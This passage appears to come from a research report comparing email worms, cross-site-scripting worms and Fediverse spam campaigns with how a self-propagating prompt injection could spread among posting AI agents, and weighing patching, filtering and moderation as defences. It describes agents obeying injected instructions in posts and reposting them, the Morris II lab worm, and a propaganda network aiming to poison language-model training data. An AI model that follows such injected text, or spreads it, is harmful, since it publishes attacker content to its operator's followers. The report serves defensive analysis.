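Prosecution came too late to affect the worms' spread. Police arrested Smith on 2 April 1999, a week after Melissa appeared, following a tip from America Online, where he had allegedly used a stolen account. GAO doubted that investigators would have found a suspect without that help. Vatis told Congress that deterrence was "the surest method of prevention". ILOVEYOU appeared less than five months after Smith pleaded guilty. Prosecutors in the Philippines dropped charges against its suspected author because no law there covered the act. SCO and Microsoft each offered a $250,000 reward over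 Mydoom, but nobody has identified its author.

### The Outlook changes of 2000

CERT/CC knew of no new vulnerability that Melissa exploited. Word was designed to run macros, and Outlook to let other programs send mail. Word had a warning that asked users whether to run a document's macros, which Vatis says protected many machines. But once a user allowed the macros to run, Melissa turned the warning off for later documents.

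Microsoft at first gave users more advice. In a statement about Melissa, Microsoft (1999) told them to delete the message unopened and check their macro settings. In June 2000, a month after ILOVEYOU, it released the Outlook E-mail Security Update for Outlook 98 and Outlook 2000, which made three main changes. Outlook would no longer open attachments of types that could run as programs, even if the user wanted to. When another program tried to read the address book or send mail, Outlook asked the user for permission, and the user had to wait a few seconds before agreeing to let it send mail. Outlook also disabled scripts inside messages by default.

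Either of the first two changes would have stopped ILOVEYOU's spread by email from most updated machines. The user could not have opened the attachment from Outlook, and if the worm had started some other way, a series of permission requests would have interrupted it before it sent any copies. These changes were made in the receiving program, and servers delivered the same mail as before. The protection therefore worked whichever server had carried the message, and administrators did not have to recognise the worm or agree with each other to block it.

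After the update, programs that synchronised Outlook with handheld organisers triggered the same requests for permission, and people who exchanged program files for legitimate reasons had to find another way to send them. Users also had to download the update separately, and many had not done so by February 2001, when a worm named after the tennis player Anna Kournikova spread widely through Outlook. It used another script attachment, which an updated copy of Outlook would have blocked. This fits Newman and colleagues' finding that protecting email users at random barely reduces an outbreak. Adoption became much less of a problem once Microsoft built the protections into Outlook 2002 and turned them on by default.

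Attackers then stopped relying on Outlook. From 2001 several major worms, including Mydoom, carried their own mail software, so they never triggered Outlook's permission prompt. Mydoom also often arrived inside a compressed file, which Outlook still allowed. The update seems to have closed one route but left the wider problem of people opening attachments unsolved. The evidence for this is the order of events, since no one ran a controlled comparison of machines with and without the update.

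The route that Melissa used stayed open much longer, until Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet in 2022. The security company Proofpoint then reported that attackers' use of attachments with macros had fallen by about two thirds in eight months, while their use of other file types had grown.

### How mail filtering became concentrated

Worms and spam led mail administrators and internet providers to start deciding which messages got through. From the late 1990s, administrators shared lists of machines that sent spam, and a mail server could check such a list before accepting a message. Worms that sent their own mail made home computers a major source of junk mail, so many internet providers stopped customers' machines from sending mail directly to other servers. The mail had to go through the provider's server, where the provider could filter it or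 cut off the customer.

Receiving servers also began to track each sender's reputation, based on how much mail it sends, how many recipients mark that mail as spam, and how many messages go to nonexistent addresses. The standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC let a receiver check whether a message really comes from the domain it names, so that the reputation attaches to the right sender. They don't check whether the message is safe, so mail that an infected computer sends through its owner's normal account can pass all three.

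Reputation works best for a company that handles a lot of mail. If a worm reaches a thousand mailboxes at a large provider and a few users report it, the provider can remove it from the other mailboxes before their owners open it. A server with 50 users may receive one copy and have nothing to compare it with. Better filtering was one reason people and companies moved to large providers, and each move gave those providers more data. By 2018 Gmail had 1.5 billion users.

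A few companies can now stop an email within minutes for much of its audience, which makes them similar to the large carriers in Moore and colleagues' simulation.

Filtering mail by the sender's reputation is hard on small servers. A new server has no reputation, and a small one may send too little mail to earn a good one. It can also be blocked because of other customers of the same hosting company, since some receivers block whole ranges of addresses. In 2022 the programmer Carlos Fenollosa gave up his personal mail server after 23 years, complaining that large providers rejected or hid its messages no matter how carefully he followed the rules. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. A competent administrator can meet those requirements, but meeting them doesn't guarantee delivery. Shared reputation scores would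 give fediverse servers some of the protection that email has, but might also make it hard for new servers to get their messages delivered.

### Where the comparison with agents holds

Patterson's three conditions from 1987 fit agents well. Many agents run the same software on the same few models. A post acts like an unsolicited executable file when an agent follows the instructions injected in it. The agent doesn't need an address book, because its followers and the readers of shared feeds will receive whatever it posts.

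In 1999, GAO was concerned that so many people used the same software. Microsoft's Office suite then accounted for an estimated 89% of revenue in its market, so one weakness exposed nearly everybody. That concentration also let Microsoft change the default for nearly everybody, as it did with Outlook. OpenClaw's developers could do the same for operators who install updates.

Injections can also exploit trust in the sender, as email worms did. CERT/CC told users to be careful with ILOVEYOU attachments no matter who sent them, because the sender would probably be someone they knew. Agents need to be just as careful with posts from accounts their operators follow, since those accounts may repost an injection.

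Prompt injections are harder for defenders to recognise than email worms. Each version of ILOVEYOU was fixed code until a person edited it, and Outlook could block a whole type of attachment without examining the contents. An injection is ordinary text that a model can reword at each hop, and defenders can't block text as a type because the agent is there to read it. The Outlook update also asked for permission before sending, and that defence transfers better. It would interrupt a chain of reposts however the text was worded, but an operator who had to approve every post would lose much of the reason for running an agent.

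The other large difference is that ILOVEYOU needed a person to open an attachment. The Commerce and Justice departments received many ILOVEYOU messages, but few people opened the attachment, which GAO attributed to training. Vatis's centre used a weekend to warn people before they returned to work. An agent may read its feed at any hour, and radio reports about a worm will not make it more careful. Researchers have already built an email worm in the laboratory that spreads without a click, using a self-copying prompt called Morris II.

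An outbreak among agents might also be harder to notice. People noticed email worms because the worms overloaded mail servers and filled inboxes with odd messages, which is how most of the agencies in GAO's inquiry learned of ILOVEYOU. If each agent added only one post to a busy feed, no server would slow down, and the agents reading the feed might have no reason to tell anyone.

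## Self-reposting posts on central and federated sites

The closest precedents for agents that read and repost are the outbreaks on MySpace in 2005 and on Twitter in 2010 and 2014. Email worms such as ILOVEYOU spread only after someone opened an attachment, whereas in these outbreaks people's browsers published a copy of the malicious code when they viewed a page or moved the mouse over a post.

All three used cross-site scripting. A web page contains text, which the browser displays, and scripts, which it runs. A site that shows its users' writing has to make sure browsers treat all of it as text. If the site misses a case, a stranger can put a script into a post, and the script runs in readers' browsers with the powers of their accounts. An agent that obeys an injected instruction is similar to those browsers, because it also acts on a stranger's text and has permission to publish.

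### Three outbreaks on sites with one owner

A 19-year-old who used the name Samy released a worm on MySpace just after midnight on 4 October 2005. MySpace had failed to keep scripts out of members' profile pages. According to Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*, anyone who viewed Samy's profile became Samy's friend and got a copy of the worm in their own profile, where it could infect the next visitor. Samy had more than 2,500 new friends after 13 hours. According to Slashdot's *Cross-Site Scripting Worm Floods MySpace*, the total passed one million in less than 24 hours, and MySpace took its whole site offline to stop the spread.

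If both figures count the same thing, the total doubled on average at least once every 76 minutes after the thirteenth hour. MySpace had 32 million members, so the worm had reached only about 3% of them. *XSS Worms & Viruses* (2007), a report by WhiteHat Security, also reports over one million altered profiles and calls Samy the first major worm of its kind.

The Twitter outbreak of 21 September 2010 exploited a flaw in Twitter's website that let some posts carry a script, which ran when a reader moved the mouse over them. Twitter said it had fixed the flaw a month earlier, but a later update to the site brought it back. Someone first used it to change the colour of posts and open a pop-up box, and other users then added code that made readers retweet the post without knowing. Creative Loafing's *The geeks who saved Twitter* (2010) traces the outbreak to a 17-year-old Australian who was experimenting.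 The person who made the retweeting version later told the BBC "I only created the worm" and said others had already been using the flaw, according to eWeek's *Twitter Says Security Flaw Patched*.

Twitter learned of the problem at 2:54 a.m. Pacific time, about half an hour after it surfaced, and had fixed the main flaw by 7:00 a.m., about four and a half hours after the first misuse. Botezatu (2010), writing for the security company Bitdefender, counted more than 2,000 posts that used the flaw while the outbreak was still under way, so the final number was probably higher. Twitter's mobile site and apps were not vulnerable.

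On 11 June 2014 a similar worm spread through TweetDeck, a Twitter-owned program for following several feeds at once. TweetDeck sometimes treated part of a post as code instead of text. According to Threatpost, a 19-year-old Austrian named Florian had found the flaw while trying to add a heart to a post, and publicly warned TweetDeck. The self-retweeting post then came from a German student's account. The Conversation notes that nobody knew whether the student was responsible or someone had hijacked the account.

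The TweetDeck worm spread without readers having to move the mouse. One post collected 38,000 retweets in two minutes, as The Christian Science Monitor's *TweetDeck temporarily brought down by XSS hack* reports, and BBC Breaking News was among the accounts affected. The worm was still spreading after TweetDeck appeared to have patched the flaw. Twitter shut the service down repeatedly after saying it had fixed the problem, according to We Live Security (2014). One possible reason is that TweetDeck windows that were already open kept running the old code until users reloaded them. Reports of the shutdown's length range from about an hour, in Business Insider India's *An Austrian Teen Discovered The Vulnerability That Set Off TweetDeck's Outage* (2014), to several hours, in The Conversation.

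In both Twitter outbreaks, someone first gave a fairly harmless demonstration of the flaw, and someone else turned it into a worm within hours. A published demonstration of a self-propagating injection might leave defenders just as little time.

The worms also took different amounts of work to clean up. Retweets point back to an original, so Twitter could remove thousands of them by deleting one post. Samy's worm wrote a new copy into each profile, as an agent does when it publishes an injection as its own post. MySpace could still clean every profile because it owned the database that stored them.

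### The Lemmy compromise of July 2023

Lemmy is Fediverse software for sharing and discussing links, and volunteers run most of its servers. On 7 July 2023, its developers announced a fix for a cross-site scripting flaw and urged administrators to upgrade as soon as possible (dessalines and nutomic, 2023, *Lemmy v0.18.1 Release*). Days later, attackers exploited another such flaw, in which a bug in how Lemmy displayed custom emoji let a post run a script in a reader's browser.

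The script stole the tokens that keep users logged in. Some belonged to administrators, and the attackers used them to deface servers and post fake announcements. In their reports, the administrators do not describe posts that copied themselves, so the incident is weak evidence of how fast a worm would spread between servers. It is better evidence of how a federated network fixes a flaw that many servers share.

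Lionir, an administrator of the server Beehaw, published a timeline of the night in US Eastern time. Attackers compromised Lemmy.world at 11 p.m. and Blahaj.zone at 12:20 a.m. Lionir shut Beehaw down five minutes later as a precaution. By 12:45 he had an idea of the cause, but there was no fix yet. Beehaw came back at 8:50 a.m. with a fix installed. While it was offline, its administrators could still reach their users through an account on a Mastodon server, which the attack did not affect.

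Lemmy.world's administrator, Ruud, was asleep when the attack began. In the site's announcement, he credited team members in the United States and early risers in Europe with handling it. A server with a single administrator would have had to wait until that person woke up.

There seems to be no complete list of the compromised servers. sunaurus's *Recap of the Lemmy XSS incident & steps for mitigation* mentions "a couple of the bigger" ones, and Tilley's *Critical Vulnerability Exploits Several Lemmy Instances* mentions Lemmy.world and "a handful" of others. Malicious comments also reached servers that weren't compromised. Beehaw's administrators found some from other servers and deleted them from its database, but saw no sign of a break-in. Only servers with custom emoji were vulnerable, so a post that was dangerous on one server could be harmless on another.

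The developers published an emergency release the day after the attack. They told administrators to install it and, if their server had any custom emoji, to replace the secret key behind its logins and restart (Lemmy, 2023). Replacing the key logged everyone out. Otherwise, an attacker could have kept using a stolen login after the update. Administrators who acted before the release had to remove their custom emoji instead, and those whose servers had received malicious posts had to find and delete them. sunaurus, who helped write the fix, warned that some administrators might have legal obligations because the attackers could have read users' private messages and email addresses.

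Beehaw had the fix just under ten hours after the first attack. Twitter took less than half as long in 2010. Twitter's fix also protected everyone who used its website, while Lemmy's protected only the users of servers whose administrators had installed it.

### How quickly volunteers install fixes

The best figures come from February 2024, when Mastodon released a fix for a flaw that let attackers impersonate and take over remote accounts. Help Net Security's *Lagging Mastodon admins urged to patch critical account takeover flaw (CVE-2024-23832)* (2024) reports that administrators had upgraded more than 66% of servers after five days. Mastodon's chief technology officer, Renaud Chaput, said that the release reached 90% of active users in less than 48 hours, whereas earlier releases had taken weeks. Large servers have most of the users and may also have more people to install updates, which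 could explain why the share of users was higher than the share of servers.

In We Distribute's *Pixelfed Urges Admins to Update After 9.9/10 CVE Reveal*, Chaput attributes the improvement to a prominent update notice that Mastodon had added to its administration pages. The same article quotes the developer of Pixelfed, a photo-sharing program for the Fediverse, as saying that 58% of its users were on updated servers five hours after a security release that month.

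Professional hosting helps too. The hosting company Mythic Beasts patched all the Mastodon servers it managed in just over an hour, according to its *Mastodon security update*. It had time to prepare because Mastodon had announced the release days in advance. Mastodon also withheld the technical details until 15 February so that administrators could update first. Lemmy's administrators had no warning because the attack came before the fix.

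Even patching within 48 hours would do little about the first outbreak of a worm that collects 38,000 reposts in two minutes, though it could prevent a second. About a third of servers would also remain unprotected for at least five days. Those servers have relatively few human users, but an operator could run any number of agents on one of them.

Moderation takes longer than patching. *Will Admins Cope?* (2023) found that Fediverse administrators often took many months to act against other servers, even ones with clearly controversial traits. Administrators can see what to install from an update notice, but blocking a server requires judging its users. They would probably face a new injection as a moderation problem, with no update to install.

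In October 2026 administrators had to respond to two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take full control of a server. *EU cybersecurity team says unpatched PHP sites may need to go offline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that PHP's developers scheduled the fixes for 14:00 UTC on 21 October, and that the European Union's cybersecurity team advised organisations that could not patch to consider going offline. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had added protective rules at 03:02 UTC, according to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026). Sites behind its filters had some protection about eleven hours before the scheduled fix, much like the customers of the large internet providers in Moore and colleagues' simulation.

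Others had to wait or shut down their servers. In *PHP2Shell*, Downes (2026) describes looking for a patched package for a personal blog that day, finding none, and setting a reminder to check again the next day. Downes also names Pixelfed among the programs that depend on PHP. Sneddon (2026), in *PHP2Shell scare sees SuperTuxKart pull its online server*, reports that the volunteer-run game took its server offline. Some Fediverse servers also went offline, including Bonn.social, according to Hof (2026) in *Fediverse Report*. No one seems to have published figures on how quickly Fediverse servers installed the PHP fixes.

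Administrators also depend on software unrelated to social networking. The German Mastodon server nrw.social went offline on 1 September 2026 after an intruder apparently used a flaw in its hosting software to install a cryptocurrency-mining program, according to its administrators (*Wir sind derzeit offline*, 2026).

Hof argues that volunteers can manage rare emergencies, but that frequent ones would turn the work into something like a paid job with permanent on-call duty. He also thinks October may have been exceptional, because AI tools could be clearing a backlog of old flaws. Volunteers already have little money or energy to spare. In a 2026 survey by IFTAS, a non-profit that supports Fediverse moderators, 65% of the servers that reported their finances ran at a loss, and about four in ten respondents had experienced burnout or come close to it in the past year. Some volunteers were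 also dealing with account takeovers in the same month as the PHP flaws.

### What a fix would be for agents

Lemmy's emergency release fixed the emoji bug and added a rule that made browsers block scripts written directly into a page. Lemmy's developers expected this rule to make attacks of this kind impossible. Browsers can enforce it because they can distinguish scripts from text. A language model has no comparable boundary between instructions and data, so developers cannot simply stop it from following instructions in posts while still letting it read them.

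The repair would also have to come from whoever supplies the agents, which is usually not the social network. MySpace and Twitter could protect their readers because the flaw was in pages that they supplied. Moltbook's owner can delete an injected post from the whole site but cannot make other people's agents resistant to the next one. A central site therefore has no advantage over a Mastodon server in repairing the agents.

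A developer that hosts its own model can update it for every agent that uses it, without waiting for operators to install anything. If most agents on a federated network used a few such models, a fix could reach them faster than Lemmy's fix reached Lemmy servers. Operators who run a model on their own machines would still have to install the fix themselves.

It is less clear what the company would change. Training a model to resist injections makes it less likely to obey them, but doesn't guarantee that it will refuse. That may still be enough to stop an outbreak, because R only has to fall below 1. Operators whose agents still obeyed would remain exposed to the injection's other instructions, and an attacker could look for wording that agents obeyed as often as before. A later version of the model might also lose some of its resistance, much as an update to Twitter's website brought back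 a flaw the company had fixed, so developers would have to repeat their tests with every new version.

Changing the program around the model could be more dependable. For example, the program could stop an agent from posting after it has read strangers' text, whatever the model does with that text. But this would prevent agents from reading posts and replying to them, which is why many people run them. Operators who manage their own software would also have to install the change. Mastodon's experience suggests that a prominent notice would help, though not with an agent that someone set up months ago and hasn't checked since.

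## Spam waves on the Fediverse, 2023 to 2026

Fediverse administrators have little experience with worms, but they have faced large spam campaigns every year since 2023. Spam is easier to stop than a self-propagating injection because its readers don't pass it on, though stopping either takes many of the same steps. Administrators who have never met must recognize that they face the same attack, tell one another about it and act on their separate servers, usually in their spare time.

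| Start | How the spammers got accounts | Where | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Mass sign-ups | Large servers open to anyone | Up to two and a half weeks |
| February 2024 | Mass sign-ups | Small servers, many of them neglected | Almost a week |
| October 2024 | Mass sign-ups | Fewer than 100 servers, mostly running Misskey | Almost all over within 48 hours |
| September 2025 | Slow sign-ups | At least 180 Mastodon servers | Still active in December 2026 |
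| September 2026 | Mass sign-ups | Many servers, including some that review applications | At least 11 days |
| October 2026 | Stolen passwords | Real users' accounts on many servers | At least six days |

### Large servers in 2023

On 4 May 2023, users of mastodon.social and mastodon.online began to receive private messages promising them credit at a cryptocurrency trading site. Krebs on Security (2023) interviewed Renaud Chaput, then a freelance developer working on Mastodon's infrastructure. The spammers had registered accounts from more than 1,500 internet addresses, followed popular users and then messaged those users' followers. At one point, sign-ups at mastodon.social jumped from about three a minute to 900 a minute. "There was nothing in the Mastodon software to detect that activity," Chaput said. Sunny Garden's *Spam Comes To The Fediverse*, a post by the administrator of a small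 server, explains that administrators also couldn't see the messages unless a recipient reported them.

Chaput briefly closed registration on both servers. Soon afterwards, somebody sent the same servers 200,000 to 400,000 requests a second for three hours, changing method several times as the team blocked them. The spam died down after mastodon.social added a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for software) to its sign-up form. By then the spammers had also started using other open servers, including mstdn.social and mastodon.world.

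The person who wrote the spam software told Krebs on Security that it had sent about 100,000 messages and earned just over $2,000, or about two cents a message. They had also recently published the code, so anyone else could run the same kind of campaign.

### Small servers in 2024

The next large wave began on 16 February 2024. It came mainly from small and even abandoned servers, whereas earlier attacks had used large ones, according to TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks*. A dispute on a Japanese server of the chat service Discord caused the wave, as Fediverse Report's *Last Week in Fediverse* noted at the time. Sunny Garden (2024) describes scripts that registered randomly named accounts on Misskey and Mastodon servers with open registration.

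Most people probably saw none of the spam. *Spammy Saturday* (Smith, 2024) mentions a poll of roughly a thousand people in which only 6% had received it, though those who did received a lot. A wave this uneven may be hard to recognise early, because an administrator whose users received no spam has no reason to look for it.

Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's chief executive at the time, urged administrators to approve each sign-up by hand and to block disposable email addresses. The developers then released Mastodon 4.2.8, which closed registration by default, and closed it automatically on any server where no administrator or moderator had logged in during the past week. Few fixes can reach neglected servers, but many of these servers would get this version without their owners doing anything, because their hosting companies update all customers' servers together.

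The release had little immediate effect on the wave, which lasted almost a week. By the end, the affected servers had either closed registration or been added to many other servers' blocklists. Sunny Garden's administrator thought the spammers had agreed on a truce or become bored, so it is unclear whether the defenders would have stopped more determined spammers.

On 8 October 2024, somebody appeared to use the same script again. It posted in a loop, mentioning ten users in each post to send them notifications. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) explains how moderators in an IFTAS discussion group dealt with the attack.

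Within an hour of the first sighting, volunteers had a shared spreadsheet of affected servers. In February, they had spent much of their effort blocking a growing number of sources and finding ways to identify the spam. They had struggled to share this information with thousands of administrators without also showing the spammers what to change. This time, fewer than 100 servers were sending the spam, while potentially 30,000 servers, relays, groups and bridges were exposed to it. The volunteers therefore decided to warn the administrators of the sending servers instead, and translated the warning into Japanese and Chinese.

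Some administrators responded within the hour by closing registration and deleting the accounts and their posts. If an administrator didn't respond within 12 hours, the volunteers complained to the company that hosted the server or had registered its domain name, and that company contacted its customer. After 24 hours, ten servers were still sending spam, and IFTAS advised other administrators to limit them. The complaints reduced the number to six "ghost ships", servers that nobody was monitoring. IFTAS added these to its Do Not Interact blocklist, which a tool called FediCheck applied automatically on its users' servers. The volunteers stopped almost all the spam within 48 hours.

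This is the best evidence that Fediverse volunteers can contain an attack quickly, but it is only one case. IFTAS thinks Mastodon's new feature that automatically closes registration probably helped. The spammers had also reused a known script, so moderators recognized the attack.

A few recipients reposted the October spam. Friendica, another Fediverse program, has groups that automatically repost messages to their members, potentially thousands of people. Bridges, which copy posts from one network to another, also carried the spam to Bluesky. These programs followed fixed rules, and IFTAS does not report that any repost triggered more reposts, as a copied prompt injection could.

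### Sign-ups that changed with each defence

The 2024 waves encouraged more servers to review applications by hand, and spammers have since started writing applications. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Aphyr, a Mastodon moderator, who strongly suspected that a company or its subcontractor was using a language model to write plausible account applications. Aphyr didn't have the time or emotional energy to screen these out regularly, knowing a mistake would cut a real person off from the community. By June 2026, fediversereport, the account for Hof's newsletter, was describing AI bots that overwhelmed the application process across the Fediverse.

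On 30 August 2026, Szell (2026), who helps run the server datasci.social, reported that attempted sign-ups by AI bots had risen by more than 1,000% in a few weeks. The server added a rule allowing only human users, though Szell expected the bots to ignore it.

In September 2026 a campaign that administrators called "Boom Protocol" began creating accounts in bulk on many servers. IFTAS's *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026), published on 11 September, reports that the method of attack had changed several times within days and that "each mitigation is quickly overcome". One administrator rejected dozens of applications by hand before installing a filter, which blocked another 59 attempts in about eight hours.

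IFTAS suspected that the attacker was reading administrators' public posts and adapting to them, so it asked people not to share too many details in public and to use private groups or email instead. One administrator, who had found a fix that took about two minutes to install, offered it only by private message. This secrecy makes sense against an attacker who is watching, but it probably leaves out the people who most need help, because someone who runs a small server alone may not belong to any private group of administrators.

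The attack lasted longer than the October 2024 wave. On 21 September the administrator of the Italian server mastodon.uno, posting as mastodon admin (2026), wrote that some of the better-equipped servers had overcome the problem but poliverso.org had gone offline several times in recent days. Mastodon's developers were still looking for a solution. Spiegel (2026), in *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか*, quotes their warning that a solution would probably involve deep changes to sign-up and might stop people from signing up through existing apps. Spiegel adds that requiring approval had moved the problem to the approval queue, where bots' applications buried those of real people.

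It's unclear how much AI contributed to this. IFTAS lists Boom Protocol on its home page under bulk account creation by generative AI agents. Administrators reported automated sign-ups and an attacker who adapted quickly, but a person editing a script could have done the same. The flood of requests in May 2023 also changed several times in three hours.

### Hijacked accounts in October 2026

Spammers can take over existing accounts instead of registering new ones. On 8 September 2026, Managing Barista and Janitor (2026), the wandering.shop administrator's account, reported that attackers had recently taken over dozens, perhaps hundreds, of accounts on dozens of servers. They had used scripts to try email addresses and passwords stolen from other websites, in case people had reused them on the Fediverse.

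A second wave followed in mid-October. IFTAS's *"share.google" Spam* (2026) describes hijacked accounts that each mentioned 30 to 40 people in a post with a link, and cites reports that some of the links led to malware. The administrator of infosec.exchange suspended hundreds of hijacked accounts in 48 hours. Only two of those accounts were on that server, so nearly all the suspensions were to protect its users from accounts hosted elsewhere.

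Administrators disagreed about how the attackers got the passwords. The infosec.exchange administrator suspected malware on users' computers, while Managing Barista and Janitor blamed old data breaches and reused passwords. If malware was the cause, changing the password might not protect an account, because the malware could steal the new one too.

Registration controls could not stop these accounts, some of which had existed for years. Hubert (2026) was still receiving the spam on 21 October, from an account whose real owner had stopped using it in 2022. Blocking also risked more harm than in the earlier waves. When spammers create the accounts, an administrator can delete all of them without hurting anyone. Hof reports that TechHub's administrators could not simply ban the server's many hijacked accounts, because they belonged to legitimate users.

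Administrators instead tried to lock the attackers out and keep the accounts. The infosec.exchange administrator published a way to end old login sessions and make owners of long-inactive accounts reset their passwords. On 18 October, Managing Barista and Janitor announced that wandering.shop would lock its unused accounts that evening, although it knew of no hijacked accounts there. IFTAS advised users to turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It also warned that filtering out the spam's links would hide some harmless posts.

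### Portal Kombat

The pro-Russian propaganda network Portal Kombat, also known as Pravda, registers Fediverse accounts, leaves them silent, sometimes for a week or longer, and then uses them to post propaganda at high volume. IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025) tracks these accounts from 15 September 2025. Some imitate BBC News or Euronews. The accounts follow one another so that more servers receive their posts, and many use a bridge to reach Bluesky.

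IFTAS had counted 571 accounts by 25 October 2025, more than 1,400 by 16 January 2026 and 2,500 by 17 April. On 29 May, IFTAS (2026) reported that the accounts were spread over 180 Mastodon servers and that administrators had suspended roughly 60% of them. That left about 1,000 online.

The main problem was getting administrators to act, rather than recognising the accounts. IFTAS's *Suspected Portal Kombat Accounts* reports 14 mistakes in 2,140 identifications, or 0.7%, although this may count only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Some administrators did not respond to warnings, and others refused to remove the accounts. When a reader asked how a decentralised system would react to an attack by a state, IFTAS replied, "Not very well." Only about 5% of servers had blocked the unmanaged servers that these accounts had come to dominate.

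IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026), an advisory of 5 December, reports that the Portal Kombat network moved its account creation to the AT Protocol in November. The network looks for hosts that have open registration and may be unmonitored. It creates only a handful of accounts a day on each host, too few to trigger sign-up rate limits. IFTAS has asked hosts that don't monitor their service to require invitation codes or close registration. It has no blocklist for AT Protocol hosts yet but may create one.

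According to IFTAS, the network intends to spread thousands of copies of the same post so that language models will take in large amounts of pro-Russian content. The advisory gives no measure of whether this works and describes no instructions to agents in the posts. Bluesky's relay and App View could hide the posts from most people, but not from a company that gathered text for its models directly from the hosts.

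### What each defence costs

Servers can control registration with a CAPTCHA, an invitation code, approval of each application, or complete closure. Smith points out that CAPTCHAs are controversial because some disabled people cannot complete them. Approval takes time and risks turning away real applicants. Spiegel's personal server accepts no new users, which avoids the problem but would not suit an administrator who wants more users. These controls mostly protect users of other servers, who would otherwise receive the spam, so an administrator who neglects them may not notice any harm. This could be one reason so many small servers were open to abuse in 2024.

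An administrator whose server receives spam can limit or suspend the server that sends it. Limiting is easy to reverse and leaves existing follows in place, and Sunny Garden considers it sufficient against private-message spam. Suspension severs follows, and lifting it does not restore them. During the May 2023 wave, at least two administrators suspended mastodon.social without realising that their users would lose those follows. The spam ended within weeks, but users on the servers that had suspended it had to rebuild their connections to the Fediverse's largest community by hand.

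*Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (2021), a study of servers running the Fediverse software Pleroma, measured this kind of collateral damage. Only 4.2% of users on blocked servers had shared harmful posts, so the rest lost contact with other servers because of what other users on their server did. The share of harmful accounts would probably be much higher on an abandoned server full of spam and much lower on mastodon.social.

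*The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024) examined 7,445 defederation events between April 2021 and May 2022, along with about 104 million posts. It compared accounts on the servers involved with similar accounts elsewhere, before and after each event. Accounts on the blocked servers became less active, but accounts on the blocking servers did not, and there was no evidence that the toxicity of posts changed. Administrators therefore seem able to defederate without reducing their own users' activity. The study covers disputes among communities of people, though, and being blocked by some servers would not make a spam script post less.

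Some servers are blocked far more widely than others. In November 2026 the FBI seized the domain name of a Mastodon server that hosted explicit and potentially illegal content. According to IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026), 92.6% of the services it monitors already blocked that server, compared with the roughly 5% that had blocked Portal Kombat's main sources. The two percentages may not cover the same set of servers, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The Mastodon server had built up a bad reputation over a long time. Portal Kombat's main sources were ordinary servers whose owners had stopped paying attention, and an administrator would need to have heard about each of them to block them all.

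Blocklists save administrators from having to identify problem servers themselves. In IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026), 58% of the services surveyed used one, up from 50% a year earlier. IFTAS maintains a separate blocklist of abandoned and unmanaged servers. According to its Portal Kombat tracking list, IFTAS checks every six hours whether known accounts are still online, and a server becomes eligible for the blocklist if its administrator does not respond or refuses to review the accounts. IFTAS said in May that the blocklist would silence or suspend most of the Portal Kombat accounts still online, for anyone who used it.

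A server that uses a blocklist has to trust whoever compiled it. In its report on the survey, IFTAS describes small communities as overwhelmed and "forced to adopt blocklists they can't vet". It predicts a move towards requiring new servers to get approval from other servers before exchanging posts with them. This would have stopped spam from newly created servers, but the spammers of 2024 used established ones. It would also make it harder for anyone to start a legitimate server.

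Warnings between administrators have none of these side effects. The administrator of the server at fault can remove the spam at its source, so nobody else has to block its users. However, volunteers have to find contact details, write to people in several languages, keep records and follow up. Warnings also fail when no one is there to read them, which is why the last six servers in October 2024 still had to be blocked.

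### Moderators' time and money

IFTAS's 2025 survey covered 184 services with about seven million accounts, roughly 42% of all known accounts on ActivityPub. These services had 290 moderators, or one for every 3,500 active accounts. The year before, there was one for every 1,200, though IFTAS cautions that the change could come from a different mix of services in the sample. Only 16.8% of services had moderation around the clock, so an attack that starts at night could run for hours on most servers before a moderator saw it.

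In the 2025 survey, 45% of administrators had three or more major responsibilities, according to IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026). The share of respondents in their first year of moderating fell from 18.4% in 2024 to 8.6% in 2025. *Labour pains* (Spencer-Smith and Tomaz, 2025) found that the difficulties differ with a server's size, theme and location, and that servers tend to adopt measures suited to their own communities. This may work well for everyday disputes, but it leaves administrators with little common procedure when the same attack hits all of them.

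In 2025, spam became the problem that respondents most wanted help with, ahead of child sexual abuse material. In the 2026 survey, which Hof summarises, IFTAS identified automated spam campaigns and generative AI agents as moderators' main challenges. Sixty percent of respondents wanted shared services to handle defence against bots and spam, and 67% wanted tools for giving some moderating powers to people they trust on other servers.

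Fediverse communities lack the money for such services. In the 2025 survey, communities that shared their finances raised $13,933 a month, or 65% of their fixed costs of $21,402. In 2026 a larger group raised €37,000, or 44% of its costs of €85,000. Among servers with more than ten accounts, 58% relied entirely on unpaid moderators.

IFTAS, which sends many of the warnings, is short of money. By January 2026 it had one full-time staff member, who was unpaid, and it could no longer run some of its services. That month it stopped reporting individual Portal Kombat accounts because the work took too long, but it had resumed by May. If an injection began to spread on the Fediverse now, the first coordinated warning might depend on whether a few volunteers were available that day.

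### How an injection would test the same defences

Warning the senders worked in October 2024 because there were far fewer senders than receivers. A self-propagating injection would turn some receivers into senders. Suppose it has an R of 3 and each new copy appears on a different server. After four hops, 121 servers would have an account that had posted it, more than the volunteers had to contact in 2024. The fifth hop would add 243. Warning the senders could still work if volunteers began after the first hop or two, or if R was only slightly above 1.

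Registration controls would matter mainly at the start, when they could make it harder for an attacker to post the first copies. The agents that spread the text further would already have accounts. Portal Kombat shows that posting the first copies may not be very difficult for an attacker who can wait. Its roughly 1,000 accounts online in May 2026 could have posted as many starting copies as there were in the earlier example. In that example, an injection with an R of 0.9 reached about 10,000 copies even though it could not sustain itself.

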